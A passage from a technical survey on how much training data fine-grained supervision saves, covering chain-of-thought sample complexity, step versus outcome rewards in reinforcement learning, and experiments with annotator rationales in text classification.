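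For a linear model, the gradient is the list of weights, so an explanation can give the approximate direction of the correct weights. If the explanation puts the weights within an angle τ of a known direction, and inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in many dimensions, the complexity term in the error bound is multiplied by about sin τ. Because that term falls as 1/√n, the amount of data needed for the same guarantee is multiplied by about sin² τ. An explanation accurate to 30 degrees therefore reduces the data needed by a factor of about 4, and one accurate to about 6 degrees reduces it by a factor of about 100. With only 100 dimensions, the full formula lowers the second figure to about 19. For a network with one hidden layer, the bound improves only if the tolerance is less than two thirds of the average weight per hidden unit, a demanding requirement.

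Pukdee and colleagues allow for the annotator being wrong. If the best rule violates the annotator's constraint, the learner can only approach the best rule that satisfies it, and more data will not remove the difference in error between the two. A loose constraint avoids this extra error but eliminates fewer rules. Because the learner sees explanations for only a sample of inputs, it needs enough of them to satisfy the constraint on new inputs, but the explained inputs don't need outcome labels.

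They tested imperfect explanations on two text datasets, from YouTube and Yelp. The explanations came from crude keyword rules, such as one that treats "delicious" as a sign of a positive review. With 150 explained examples and 500 unlabeled ones, their method was more accurate than the alternatives for most of the labeled-set sizes they tried. They expect constraints from explanations to help mainly when labels are scarce, since enough outcome labels lead to a good model anyway.

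### Longer reasoning and the number of examples

The theory of intermediate steps usually considers a model that writes a chain of thought, a sequence of T tokens whose last token is the answer. The model uses the same rule to produce each token from the text so far. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) compares learning from whole chains with learning from answers alone. Let d be the VC dimension of the set of possible rules for producing one token. With answers alone, the number of examples needed for an error of ε can grow as d·T/ε, and for some sets of rules no learner can avoid this. With whole chains, it grows at most as d·log T/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors in ε.

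Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, proved that the amount of data needed does not depend on the chain length T when learners see the chain. With answers alone, it can grow with T at almost any rate from not at all to proportionally, depending on the set of rules. For chains of 1,000 steps, seeing the chain can therefore reduce the worst-case data requirement about a thousandfold for one set of rules and negligibly for another. Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, then gave a simple method that achieves the best possible rate for binary tokens, which is d/ε plus a term for the desired confidence. The method trains several models on random resamples of the chains and chooses each token by majority vote.

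These results explain why long chains need not require more data, but they give little information about how much seeing a chain reduces the data needed. If the number of candidate rules is finite, Joshi and colleagues get the same bound on the number of examples with and without the steps, of order log|H|/ε, where |H| is the number of rules. The bound therefore predicts no reduction, even for a chain that identifies the rule completely, because they bound the chance of an error anywhere in the chain and use it as a limit on the chance of a wrong answer. A rule whose chains are wrong on 20% of inputs may give a wrong answer on only 1%, and this method does not account for the difference.

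### CoT information

Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, measure that difference directly. For the intended rule h* and a rival h, they define

I(h*, h) = −ln P(h and h* give the same steps and the same answer)

where the probability is over random inputs. The CoT information I(ε) is the smallest value of I(h*, h) among all rivals whose answers are wrong on more than a share ε of inputs. It measures how quickly the examples eliminate the bad rule that is hardest to detect.

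Suppose a rival to the intended behavior gives the wrong answer on 1% of inputs but differs somewhere in its steps or answer on 20%. It matches an outcome label 99% of the time, so it takes 299 examples to reduce the chance that it matches every label to below 5%. If the labels also show the steps, 14 examples are enough, because the rival matches only 80% of them.

The general result follows from the same calculation. Each bad rule survives m examples with probability at most e^(−m·I(ε)), and there are at most |H| bad rules. The chance that any of them survives is therefore at most δ if

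m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / I(ε)

The formula for outcome labels has ε in place of I(ε), so the predicted amount of data is I(ε)/ε times as large with outcome labels as with step labels. For infinite sets of rules, a VC dimension d replaces ln|H|, and the requirement is about d/ε with outcome labels and d/I(ε) with step labels, apart from a logarithmic factor. If the intended rule is among the candidates, I(ε) is never less than ε, so the steps cannot make this guarantee worse.

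Altabaa and colleagues also prove two lower bounds. With fewer than ln(1/δ)/I(ε) examples, the probability is at least δ that some rule with an error of at least ε still matches all the data. This bound confirms the role of I(ε) but does not account for the number of candidate rules. The second bound does, and it also allows for mistakes in the recorded steps. It grows with the logarithm of the number of rules that differ from one another by at least ε, and falls as the average information between pairs of rules increases. Noisier steps raise the number of examples required. The upper bound depends on the wrong rule that is hardest to distinguish from the correct one, while the second lower bound depends on an average over pairs of rules, so the two don't always match.

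They tested the prediction on finite automata, simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time, move between states, and then accept or reject the string. The outcome label is the accept-or-reject verdict, and the chain is the sequence of states. For strings of 10 symbols, the theory predicted a data ratio of about 600 for learning the target automaton without error. Over 500 random trials, the measured ratio was between 100 and 1,000. Longer strings increased the predicted ratio, because each one uses more of the automaton's transitions. They also showed the learner only the first part of each sequence, and found that most of the information came from the early states.

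In a second simulation, a rule generates 16 bits in sequence, each from a weighted sum of the previous eight. Each weight is −1, 0 or 1, so there are 3⁸ = 6,561 candidate rules. The predicted ratio was about 6 and the measured ratio was about 5. The final bit gives more information about the rule than in the first simulation. The lowest error of any wrong rule was about 5%, while I(ε) was about 0.32.

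The agreement is good evidence for the formula, but the learner in these simulations could list every rule consistent with the data and choose one at random. Neural networks can't do that, so a ratio of 600 on a small automaton can't be used to predict the ratio for language models.

The formula extends to mixed data. If there are γ answer-only examples for each example with steps, the denominator becomes γε + I(ε). When one example with steps is as informative as six answer-only examples, adding six answer-only examples for each one halves the number of examples with steps needed.

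### When the steps add nothing

The steps don't reduce the data needed if they can vary independently of the answer. Suppose each solution begins by restating the question, and any way of restating it can be paired with any way of answering. A rival hypothesis can then match the restatement perfectly and still answer wrongly, so only the answer can eliminate it, and I(ε) is no greater than it would be without the steps. If the chain instead reveals the whole rule, as the rationale in the parity example does, I(ε) is infinite and one example is enough. Between these extremes, a chain that contains T independent examples of the rule provides as much information as T outcome labels.

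The formula can also miss a saving, because it depends only on the rival rule that is hardest to eliminate. In the parity example, a rule with the right pair and the wrong third bit always matches the intermediate label, so each example has a 1/2 chance of eliminating it with or without that label. The formula therefore predicts no saving, although the label reduces the minimum from 28 examples to 19.

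Training on intermediate steps can do harm if no candidate rule can reproduce them. Altabaa and colleagues describe data in which some rule gets every answer right but every rule gets every chain of steps wrong. A learner that minimizes errors on the chains can't distinguish between the rules, because they all score equally badly, while a learner that ignores the chains can find the right one. A small model trained on solutions that skip steps it can't perform might have a similar problem. For such data, the guarantee depends on whether reducing errors in the chains also reduces errors in the answers, which it may not.

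### Rules that agree on all the training data

In a variant of the parity example, bits 7 and 8 are always equal in the training data. The intended rule is the parity of bits 1, 2 and 7, but the parity of bits 1, 2 and 8 gives the same answer on every training example, so a million outcome labels are no better than 34 at separating the two. Which rule the model learns depends on the biases of its architecture and training method. If the two bits later vary independently, the rule that uses bit 8 will be wrong on half of all inputs.

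A single rationale that names bit 7 eliminates the spurious rule. No number of outcome labels can do this, so the data ratio is infinite. But an intermediate label that gives the parity of bits 1 and 2 does not help, because both rules produce the same value for that step. A finer label resolves the ambiguity only if the two rules would produce different labels on the training data.

An appendix to *CoT Information* quantifies this argument. Altabaa and colleagues define a version of I(ε) that considers all rules with an error above ε on the test distribution, but measures how often their steps and answers match the intended rule's on the training distribution. The number of examples needed is again (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) divided by this quantity, which, unlike the original I(ε), can be smaller than ε. With outcome labels alone, the quantity is zero if a spurious rule gives the same answers as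 the intended rule on all the training data, and the required number of examples is then infinite.

Finite automata show how labeling intermediate steps can help. Suppose an automaton has four states and two possible input symbols, and can get to any reachable state within three symbols. There are 4⁸ = 65,536 possible transition tables. If the training strings are random and long enough to get to every reachable state, the information is at least 2⁻⁴ = 1/16, so about 250 strings with their state sequences are enough for 99% confidence. The guarantee then covers test strings of any length, because the state sequences reveal the transitions. In the simulations, training on strings of five symbols still gave much information about behavior on longer ones.

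The argument can fail when a model produces its reasons and its answers separately. A CoinRun agent that has to mark the coin as well as move could learn to mark it correctly and still always go right, as in the case of independent steps. The mark would then eliminate neither rule for moving. Constraints like those Pukdee and colleagues study avoid this problem because they apply to the rule that produces the answer. Requiring the agent's movement to respond to the coin and not to the right-hand wall would directly eliminate "go right to the wall". But the annotator's mark would have to be precise, because a box that contained both the coin and the wall behind it would fit either rule.

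## Theory of step rewards against outcome rewards

The results on intermediate steps so far concern a learner that copies correct chains. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own steps and receives rewards for them, so it must also learn which steps to change. Theorists have compared rewarding every step with giving a single reward at the end. The difference in data needed ranges from negligible to exponential, depending on their assumptions.

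### The credit-assignment problem

The standard setting is a Markov decision process. A learner starts in a state, takes an action, moves to a new state, and repeats this for H steps, called the horizon. The next state depends only on the current state and action. Each action a in state s earns a reward r(s, a). A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions, and a policy is a rule for choosing actions. The learner tries to find a policy with a high expected total reward. With process supervision, the learner observes the reward for each step, and with outcome supervision it observes only the total.

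If a 20-step trajectory earns 13 points, a learner that receives only the total must compare it with other trajectories to find out which actions earned the points, which is known as the credit-assignment problem.

Learning from outcome rewards can take only a few times as much data as learning from step rewards. Suppose a game has 20 steps with two possible actions, A and B, at each step, and no choice affects what happens later. The data come from players who chose by flipping a coin, and the rewards contain no noise. With step rewards, the learner only has to see both actions at every step, which takes about 7 trajectories on average. With only the total reward from each trajectory, it has to solve for the total from always choosing B and the difference between A and B at each step. These 21 unknowns require at least 21 trajectories, so the data ratio is about 3.

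### Coverage of actions and coverage of trajectories

In offline reinforcement learning, the learner has to use a fixed dataset to evaluate policies that behave differently from the one that produced the data. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) compares two measures of how well the data cover a new policy.

- State-action coverage, C_sa, compares single decisions. For each state and action, divide the probability that the new policy reaches that state and takes that action by the same probability for the data policy. C_sa is the largest of these ratios.
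- Trajectory coverage, C_traj, is the largest such ratio for whole trajectories.

Lower numbers mean better coverage. For the policy that always chooses A in the coin-flip game, C_sa is 2 because the data contain A half the time at each step. But C_traj is 1,048,576 because a coin-flipping player chooses A 20 times in a row with probability 1/2²⁰. With 100 steps, C_sa is still 2, while C_traj is about 10³⁰.

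A learner with step rewards can evaluate each action separately, so the amount of data it needs depends on C_sa. An outcome label applies to a whole trajectory, so the conventional view was that the data needed for outcome supervision depends on C_traj. The 21 equations in the coin-flip game suggest that this view is too pessimistic.

### Converting total rewards into step rewards

Jia and colleagues prove that C_sa is enough for outcome supervision too. Their method has four steps:

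1. Split the trajectories into two halves.
2. On the first half, find the step-reward function r̂ whose sums best match the observed totals, by minimizing the squared difference between Σr̂(s, a) and the total R.
3. On the second half, fill in the missing step rewards with r̂.
4. Run any offline algorithm designed for step rewards.

Suppose totals lie between 0 and 1, and the true reward function is one of |𝓡| candidates. With probability at least 1 − δ, the value that r̂ assigns to any policy then differs from the policy's true value by at most a constant times

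H^(3/2) · √(C_sa · ln(|𝓡|/δ) / n)

where n is the number of trajectories. To reduce this error to ε, the learner needs about H³·C_sa·ln(|𝓡|/δ)/ε² trajectories. C_sa has to be bounded for every policy that the algorithm might choose. In a variant that judges poorly covered policies pessimistically, only the best policy has to be covered.

The proof is difficult because errors in r̂ can cancel. If r̂ is 0.3 too high at one step and 0.3 too low at another, its totals can match all the data, but a new policy might reach the first step without the second. A change-of-measure lemma limits this problem. Let f(τ) be the error in r̂'s total for a trajectory τ. Up to logarithmic factors, the average of f² under the new policy is at most about H³·C_sa times its average under the data policy.

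The proof relies on the Markov property. Suppose the data policy often reaches a state by two routes, and r̂ is 0.3 too high on one and 0.3 too low on the other. Later errors cannot cancel both, because what happens after that state doesn't depend on the route. The totals would be wrong on much of the data, so least squares would not have selected r̂. The accumulated error must therefore be nearly the same for every route to a commonly visited state. States where this fails are rare in the data, and the new policy visits them at most C_sa times as often as the data policy does.

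The lemma does not guarantee that each fitted step reward is correct. If r̂ adds 0.1 to the reward for every action at step 1 and subtracts 0.1 from the reward for every action at step 2, the totals stay the same. The fitted rewards can rank policies correctly and still be wrong for individual steps, so they are a poor substitute for labels meant to show where a mistake occurred.

A second limitation concerns language models. If each token is an action and the state is all the text so far, the last state contains the whole trajectory, so C_sa essentially becomes C_traj, as Jia and colleagues note. Outcome supervision still has no exponential disadvantage in their bound, but the guarantees for both kinds of supervision may be too weak to be useful. However, coverage can be good if the starting model is strong. For example, a model that gets each of 20 steps right with independent probability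 0.9 solves 12% of problems. A policy that produces only this model's correct solutions, in the same proportions, has a C_traj of 1/0.12, or about 8.

### Preferences and rollouts

The same reduction works for preferences between whole trajectories. The learner fits r̂ with the Bradley–Terry model instead of least squares. If total rewards range from 0 to V, the error bound gains a factor of V·e^(2V), so the number of comparisons needed grows with V²·e^(4V), which is about 55 for V = 1 and about 1.5 million for V = 3. Jia and colleagues attribute the exponential part to the Bradley–Terry model itself. When one trajectory is much better, annotators almost always choose it, so further comparisons provide little information about how much better it is. The paper proves a similar bound for DPO in environments without random transitions.

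If the learner can restart from any state, it can also estimate step rewards from outcomes by completing the trajectory many times from that state. The step reward could be the Q-value, which is the expected reward from taking an action and then following some fixed policy. It could also be the advantage, which is the Q-value minus the policy's expected reward from that state. Jia and colleagues prove that maximizing the total advantage leads to the best policy for any choice of fixed policy, while maximizing the total Q-value may not.

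A two-step example shows the difference. Action X earns 0.5 immediately and nothing afterwards, while action Y earns nothing immediately and 0.4 at the next step, so X is better. But summing the Q-values over both steps gives 0.5 for X and 0.8 for Y, because Y's Q-value is 0.4 at each step and the sum counts its later reward twice. If the fixed policy chooses X and Y equally often, the advantages are +0.05 for X and −0.05 for Y, which correctly ranks X above Y.

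### How much a polynomial factor can cost

Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision is no harder than process supervision "up to polynomial factors in horizon." Such factors can still be large. If H is the number of steps, H³ is 8,000 for 20 steps and a million for 100. These numbers don't measure how much more data outcome rewards need than step rewards, because the data needed for step rewards also grows with H, and an upper bound may overstate the amount needed.

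Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, determined the data requirement more exactly. They let each step's reward range from 0 to 1, so the total over H steps can reach H. Outcome supervision then needs about H⁴·C_sa/ε² trajectories, and they prove that no algorithm can improve on the dependence on H and ε. This is H times the worst case for step rewards. For 20-step trajectories, outcome supervision would need about 20 times as many trajectories, ignoring constants and logarithms. But each trajectory with step rewards has 20 labels, so the total number of labels would be about the same.

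Their hard case resembles the coin-flip game, with two actions and no randomness in the transitions, so the extra data is needed only because the rewards are combined into one number. A rough calculation explains the fourth power. If a loss of ε is spread evenly over H steps, each choice contributes only ε/H. An outcome label that is always either 0 or H can have a standard deviation of order H. Averaging n labels reduces the noise to about H/√n, which falls below ε/H once n exceeds H⁴/ε².

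The result therefore depends on the kind of noise. If the noise in the total is the sum of H independent errors, one per step, its standard deviation is only of order √H. The same calculation then gives H³/ε², which is no more than the worst case for step rewards.

*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) studied this second kind of noise with a learner that collects its own data. Each trajectory was divided into m equal segments, and the learner received the sum of the noisy rewards in each. The paper measured regret, the total reward lost during training compared with always using the best policy. The best achievable regret barely depended on m, so adding labels within a trajectory saved little data.

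### Verdicts that are not sums

In these results, the expected outcome label is the sum of the step rewards, or annotators compare trajectories by that sum. Many real outcomes are not judged by such a sum. A mathematical proof, for example, is valid only if every step is valid.

Ren and Xie analyze this case by giving each step a reward of 0 or 1 and defining the outcome as the product of the step rewards. They prove that an offline learner may need on the order of 2^H trajectories, even when transitions are deterministic and the data cover states and actions well. In a version of the coin-flip game with one right action per step, a random player succeeds about once in a million trajectories. Until the data contain a success, every outcome label is 0, and there is almost no way to tell which actions are right. With step rewards, a single trajectory reveals the right action at every step,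 because a 0 means the other action was right.

This is the strongest theoretical argument for step labels on multi-step reasoning, but it assumes the data contain almost no successes. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time produces a correct 20-step solution about once in eight attempts, so outcome labels would quickly become informative. The exponential data requirement applies mainly to problems the current model almost never solves.

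Yes-or-no feedback creates a related problem even if the underlying rewards add up. Du and colleagues also considered an annotator who gives each segment a thumbs up with probability σ(segment's total reward), where σ is the same curve as in the Bradley–Terry model. The curve is nearly flat far from zero. Totals of 9 and 10 give a thumbs up with probability 99.988% and 99.995%, so the annotator's verdict can hardly distinguish them. In the bound on regret, this appears as a factor of exp(H·r_max/(2m)), where r_max is the largest possible step reward. With H = 20 and r_max = 1, it falls as the number of segments increases:

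| Segments per trajectory | Factor in the regret bound |
|---|---|
| 1 | 22,026 |
| 2 | 148 |
| 4 | 12 |
| 20 | 1.6 |

The paper proves a nearly matching lower bound, so the exponential dependence is unavoidable. Most of the reduction comes from the first few divisions, which suggests that labeling every step may be unnecessary.

*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) likewise found, in simulations with 1 to 24 segments, that more segments helped with yes-or-no feedback but made little difference when the feedback was a sum. With yes-or-no feedback, regret also generally increased when the segments were uneven, especially if one was very long.

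### Learning by exploration

An online learner chooses which trajectories to try, so it has no fixed dataset whose coverage can be measured. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) uses coverability instead. The coverability coefficient, C_cov, is the lowest C_sa that any single data distribution could achieve for all the policies under consideration. It is small if different policies tend to reach the same states.

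Their algorithm learns from outcomes with about C_cov·d·H³/ε² trajectories, where d measures the complexity of the candidate reward and value functions. A leading algorithm for step rewards needs fewer trajectories by a factor of about H. The result also extends to preferences.

Offline, the learner could fit step rewards first and choose a policy afterwards. Doing this repeatedly while exploring can fail, as one of Chen and colleagues' examples shows. There are two steps, only the second choice matters, and two reward functions are possible:

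| | First step | Second step, action 1 | Second step, action 2 | Best total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| Alternative | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

Under both functions, action 2 leads to a total reward of 0.39. A learner that happens to adopt the alternative function rates action 2 higher, so it keeps choosing that action and observing 0.39. It never tries action 1, which would reveal the mistake. Observing the reward for the first step even once would show which function is correct.

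Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing the reward function and the policy's estimated value together, favoring the most optimistic combination that fits the data. Under the true rewards, the estimated value is 0.40, so the learner tries action 1. This makes outcome supervision workable in theory, but the optimization requires a lot of computation. They also give a simpler algorithm for environments without random transitions.

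### A two-step problem with an exponential gap

Chen and colleagues also construct a problem in which outcome rewards are exponentially worse, although it has only two steps and the learner knows all the transitions. The learner chooses one of N directions in a d-dimensional space, and one of those directions is the hidden target. Let x be the similarity between the chosen direction and the target, which is 1 for the target itself and at most b for any other choice. The rewards are

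first step: ⅓·(1 + x + max(0, x − b))

second step: ⅓·(1 − x)

total: ⅔ + ⅓·max(0, x − b)

The second reward falls as the choice gets closer to the target, so the learner can use it to find the target. Existing methods for linear rewards find a nearly optimal policy in about d²/ε² trajectories. But the two x terms cancel in the total, so every wrong direction has an expected total of exactly ⅔, however close it is to the target. A learner that sees only the total has to try the directions one by one.

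The number of directions can grow exponentially with d, reaching about 1.5^(d/2) in the paper's construction with b = ⅔, or roughly 640 million for d = 100. Without noise, the second-step rewards from 100 linearly independent directions would be enough to calculate the target.

The earlier upper bound relies on coverability, which is poor in this problem. Each direction leads to a different state, so no data distribution can cover all of them well, and C_cov equals N. The upper bound for outcome rewards is therefore exponential too, so the two results do not contradict each other. A learner with step rewards does better because it can use the linear pattern to predict rewards for directions it has never tried.

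With good coverage, step rewards reduce the data needed by at most a polynomial factor when the total reward is the sum of the step rewards. They can reduce it by an exponential factor if the learner has to generalize to untried actions and the pattern it would use can't be seen in the total. Language models have to generalize because they can never try most possible replies. But the pattern is hidden in this problem because the second step's reward exactly cancels the linear part of the first's, and the theorem doesn't show how often real tasks come close to that.

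### The claimed n/ln n ratio for verifiers

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis, claims that training a verifier on solutions of n steps requires about n/ln n times as many examples with outcome labels as with step labels. A verifier is a model that reads a finished solution and decides whether it is correct. The ratio is 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100.

The thesis tests the claim on MATH, a set of competition problems, where solutions averaged 14.3 steps. The formula predicts a ratio of 5.4 at that length, or 4.1 after an adjustment for errors in the step labels. The measured ratio was 4.8 ± 0.3, for verifiers with an error rate of 15%. This is a useful measurement, but a single average length cannot establish how the ratio grows with the number of steps. A ratio of n^0.6, for instance, would be 4.9 at 14.3 steps, which is also consistent with the measurement, and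 15.8 at 100 steps.

The proof is less convincing. With T training examples, the thesis gives an upper bound of D·n·ln(T/n)/T on the error from step labels and a lower bound of D·n·ln(T)/T on the error from outcome labels, where D measures the complexity of the verifiers. Both bounds contain the factor n, so their ratio is ln(T)/ln(T/n), not n/ln n. For n = 20 and T = 10,000, this ratio is only about 1.5, and it approaches 1 as T grows. A longer proof in the appendix uses a weaker lower bound for outcome labels, which is compatible with no saving.

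Guo also states that the ratio holds if and only if the models generating the solutions satisfy a condition called chain non-redundancy. The condition, as the main text defines it, requires two possible models that give the same distribution of final answers but sometimes differ in their intermediate steps. Almost any realistic class of models satisfies this. Two models that differ only in how they restate the question would be enough, although labels on such steps save no data. The condition also allows the models to differ at just one step, however long the solution is, so it gives no reason for the saving to grow with n.

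The appendix describes non-redundancy differently, to mean that each step adds information that earlier steps do not determine. A saving that grows with n is more plausible under this version, since each labeled step could act somewhat like a separate example. But the thesis's suggested test uses the main text's version. The test is to train two models from different random seeds and check whether their steps differ while their final accuracy matches. Most pairs of models would probably pass, so the test is a weak guide to whether step labels are worth buying.

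## Experiments with human rationales in text classification

Highlighted words are among the easiest fine-grained labels to collect, and text classification experiments directly test whether highlights from real annotators reduce the data needed. *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007) used 2,000 film reviews, half positive and half negative. In 1,800 of the reviews, one of the three researchers highlighted phrases that indicated whether someone should see the film or avoid it, an average of 8.55 per review. The other 200 reviews were the test set.

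### Contrast examples

The classifier was a linear SVM with one weight for each of 17,744 words and punctuation marks. For every highlighted phrase, Zaidan and colleagues made a contrast example by deleting that phrase from the review. A good classifier should be less confident without the phrase, so they added the constraint

yᵢ(w·xᵢ − w·vᵢⱼ) ≥ μ(1 − ξᵢⱼ)

where xᵢ is the review, vᵢⱼ is the same review without its j-th highlighted phrase, μ is the required drop in confidence, and ξᵢⱼ is slack. The learner minimizes ½‖w‖² + C·Σξᵢ + C_contrast·Σξᵢⱼ, subject to these constraints and the usual ones for the labels. A low C_contrast lets the learner ignore highlights that fit poorly with the rest of the data.

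The classifier uses only the presence or absence of each word, so xᵢ − vᵢⱼ contains just the words that disappear from the review when the phrase is removed. If the annotator highlights "the romance was enchanting" in a positive review, the constraint pushes the combined weight of those four words upward. Training must still determine that "enchanting" matters rather than "was", but among four candidates instead of several hundred. With 1,600 reviews, the highlights add about 13,700 such constraints. SVM+ would have reduced all the highlights in a review to a single weight for that review.

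### The saving in reviews and in hours

| Training reviews | No highlights | Highlights on half | Highlights on all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 86.9% | 89.2% | 89.3% |
| 1,600 | 88.5% | 91.7% | 92.2% |

Training on 800 reviews with highlights gave higher accuracy than training on 1,600 without them, so the data ratio at that level is above 2. A power law for error with no floor, drawn through the two label-only results, has an exponent of about 0.19. On that curve, label-only training would need about 2,350 reviews to match the 89.3% accuracy reached with 800 highlighted reviews, and about 12,600 to match the 92.2% reached with 1,600. These figures give data ratios of 2.9 and 7.9.

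These ratios are rough. The label-only curve rises by 1.6 points between the two sizes, which is about three reviews in a test set of 200, and training on 800 highlighted reviews beats training on 1,600 plain ones by less than two test reviews. The advantage at equal size is better supported, since it was statistically significant at every size tested. The researchers also tuned the classifier on labeled reviews from outside the smaller training sets. This may have favored the method with highlights, because it has three settings to tune and the ordinary SVM has only one.

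The first highlights provided most of the benefit. Marking half the reviews worked almost as well as marking all of them, and keeping a random fraction of the highlights on every review gave similar results. But the highlights could not replace the rest of the text. A classifier trained on only the highlighted phrases did worse than one trained on reviews with those phrases removed.

In a separate timing study of four people, labeling and highlighting together took 1.6, 1.9, 2.4 and 4.5 times as long as labeling alone. If the data ratio is 2.9, highlighting would save time for the first three people but lose time for the fourth. At a typical factor of 2, labeling and highlighting 800 reviews takes as long as labeling 1,600. Labeling all 800 but highlighting only half takes a quarter less time and gives 89.2% accuracy, against 88.5% for the 1,600 plain labels.

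### Predicting the highlights

*Modeling Annotators* (Zaidan and Eisner, 2008) replaced contrast examples with a second training objective, because it is less clear how to delete part of an image than a phrase from a text. The learner maximizes the probability of the labels and also of the highlights, using a model of how annotators choose what to mark.

The annotator model had access to each word only through the word's weight in the classifier, so it could not learn directly that people tend to highlight "great." The learner could account for a highlight on "great" only by raising that word's weight. Because the highlights and the labels depend on the same weights, this design closes the loophole that lets a CoinRun agent mark the coin correctly and still always go right.

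With 100 training reviews, the second objective raised accuracy by 3 to 6 points for each of four annotators, from 70–73% to 74–77%. With 20 reviews, the gains were 1.4 to 3.2 points. It also generally did better than contrast examples, though many of those differences were not significant.

*Automatically Generating Annotator Rationales to Improve Sentiment Classification* (2010) found that highlights produced by a program helped as much as human ones. Much of what the annotators supplied may therefore have been general knowledge of which phrases express an opinion, and a learner could get that knowledge elsewhere.

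### Highlights in neural networks

A neural network has no single weight for each word, so researchers developed other ways to use highlights:

- Supervised attention trains the network's attention weights, which control how much it draws on each word, to match the highlights.
- A gradient penalty raises the training loss when the output is sensitive to words the annotator did not highlight.
- Rationale prediction trains one part of the network to select the highlighted words and another part to classify the text from that selection.

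Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) reviewed these approaches in *What to Learn, and How* and concluded that the approaches had generally failed to improve accuracy significantly. They suspected that the problem was treating every highlighted word, and every annotator's set of highlights, as equally useful.

To find out which highlights were useful, they gave a trained BERT model only the highlighted text. On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, accuracy rose from 68% to 74%, so keeping only the highlights removed distracting material. Accuracy stayed about the same on FEVER, a dataset for checking claims against Wikipedia, and fell on e-SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

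Also training the model on highlighted text raised its accuracy on e-SNLI to nearly 100%, but this probably overstates the value of the highlights. The e-SNLI annotators followed different highlighting rules for different labels. For "neutral" pairs, for instance, they could mark words only in the second sentence, so the position of the highlights partly reveals the label.

Carton and colleagues then introduced errors into the MultiRC highlights. Removing about 40% of the highlighted words eliminated the highlights' advantage over the full text, while adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm. A network that learns to predict highlights should therefore err toward selecting too much. The highlights were also uneven in quality. For 26% of the examples, the model answered wrongly when given only the highlighted text, though it got about a quarter of these right from the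 full text.

They tested four changes to rationale prediction. The first penalized the network more for missing a highlighted word, and the second had it select whole sentences. The third tagged the selected words as important instead of hiding the others, and the fourth ignored highlights that led the model to a wrong answer.

| Dataset | Labels only | Standard rationale prediction | Best modified version |
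|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 68.1% | 67.0% | 71.2% |
| FEVER | 90.2% | 90.7% | 91.5% |
| e-SNLI | 89.7% | 87.8% | 90.1% |

The improvements over labels alone were significant on MultiRC and FEVER but not on e-SNLI, which matches the order expected from the tests on highlighted text. Penalizing missed words more heavily helped most consistently. Ignoring the unhelpful highlights didn't help on any dataset and lowered performance on e-SNLI by about 3 points, possibly because it left less data for learning to predict highlights.

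Each "best" result comes from a search over 72 combinations of settings, or 36 for e-SNLI, so some of the gain may be due to the search. The experiment gives no learning curves, so converting the gain into a data saving requires assuming how error falls with more data. If error follows a power law with no floor, the MultiRC gain is equivalent to having 1.3 times as much data with an exponent of 0.35, or 4.3 times as much with an exponent of 0.07.

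### Written explanations

A written explanation can state a relation between words that highlighting can't. If an annotator only highlights "woman" and "person," the highlights don't show whether every woman is a person or every person is a woman. For *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) collected written explanations as well as highlights for the roughly 570,000 sentence pairs in the existing SNLI dataset. In one pair, one sentence says that an adult holds a stick and the other says that an adult is empty-handed. The annotator explained that holding a stick requires using one's hands.

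Camburu and colleagues added a component to a recurrent network so that it would write an explanation as well as predict the label. Averaged over five runs, test accuracy was 83.96% with explanations and 84.01% without, so the explanations did not reduce the number of labels needed. When the network wrote the explanation first and a second network inferred the label from it, accuracy fell to about 82%.

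The human explanations did contain the necessary information, since a classifier that read only them recovered the label 96.8% of the time. But the network could learn to explain without changing how it classified. Only 35% of its explanations were correct among 80 test pairs that it labeled correctly. This resembles the theoretical case in which the steps vary independently of the answer.

SNLI's test set may understate the benefit because it has the same spurious cues as the training data, such as the words "nobody" and "sleeping," which appear mostly in contradictions. A network that read only the second sentence labeled 66 of 100 pairs correctly, but a similar network wrote correct explanations for only about 7, so shortcuts are much less useful for explaining than for labeling. But even on two other datasets, accuracy rose by less than 0.3 points, well within the variation between runs.

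### When a model can use an explanation

In *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal used an artificial task to test when explanations help. Each input was a list of 20 integers, and the label depended on whether one particular integer appeared more often than another. A code at the start of the list determined which two integers to compare. There were 500 codes, with ten training examples for each, and the explanation named the integers that went with the code.

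The language model RoBERTa scored about 62% after training on 5,000 examples without explanations, and 87% after training on 50,000. With explanations, 5,000 examples were enough to score over 98%. This suggests that explanations can reduce the data needed more than tenfold, but the model was still given retrieved explanations after training, so the result doesn't show how much they reduce it when they are available only during training.

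The same method gave no significant improvement on e-SNLI or on TACRED and SemEval, two datasets for identifying relations between people or things. The largest gain was 0.63 points, on TACRED with 10,000 examples. Doubling the TACRED examples from 5,000 to 10,000 without explanations gained 1.28 points. TACRED and SemEval are weak tests because they had only 169 and 203 explanations, but e-SNLI had one for every training example.

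Hase and Bansal propose six conditions for success. The most general is that the explanation must help the model infer something relevant that it could not infer as well from the input alone. For example, the explanation "Not all babies are blonde" does not help a model that already knows this. For retrieval to work, an easily computed feature, like the code in the artificial task, must link new inputs to old explanations. The explanations must be relevant to more than one example, and the classifier must be able to interpret them. The classifier and the retrieval system must also each work reasonably well before the other can learn from it.

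### Rationales written by large models

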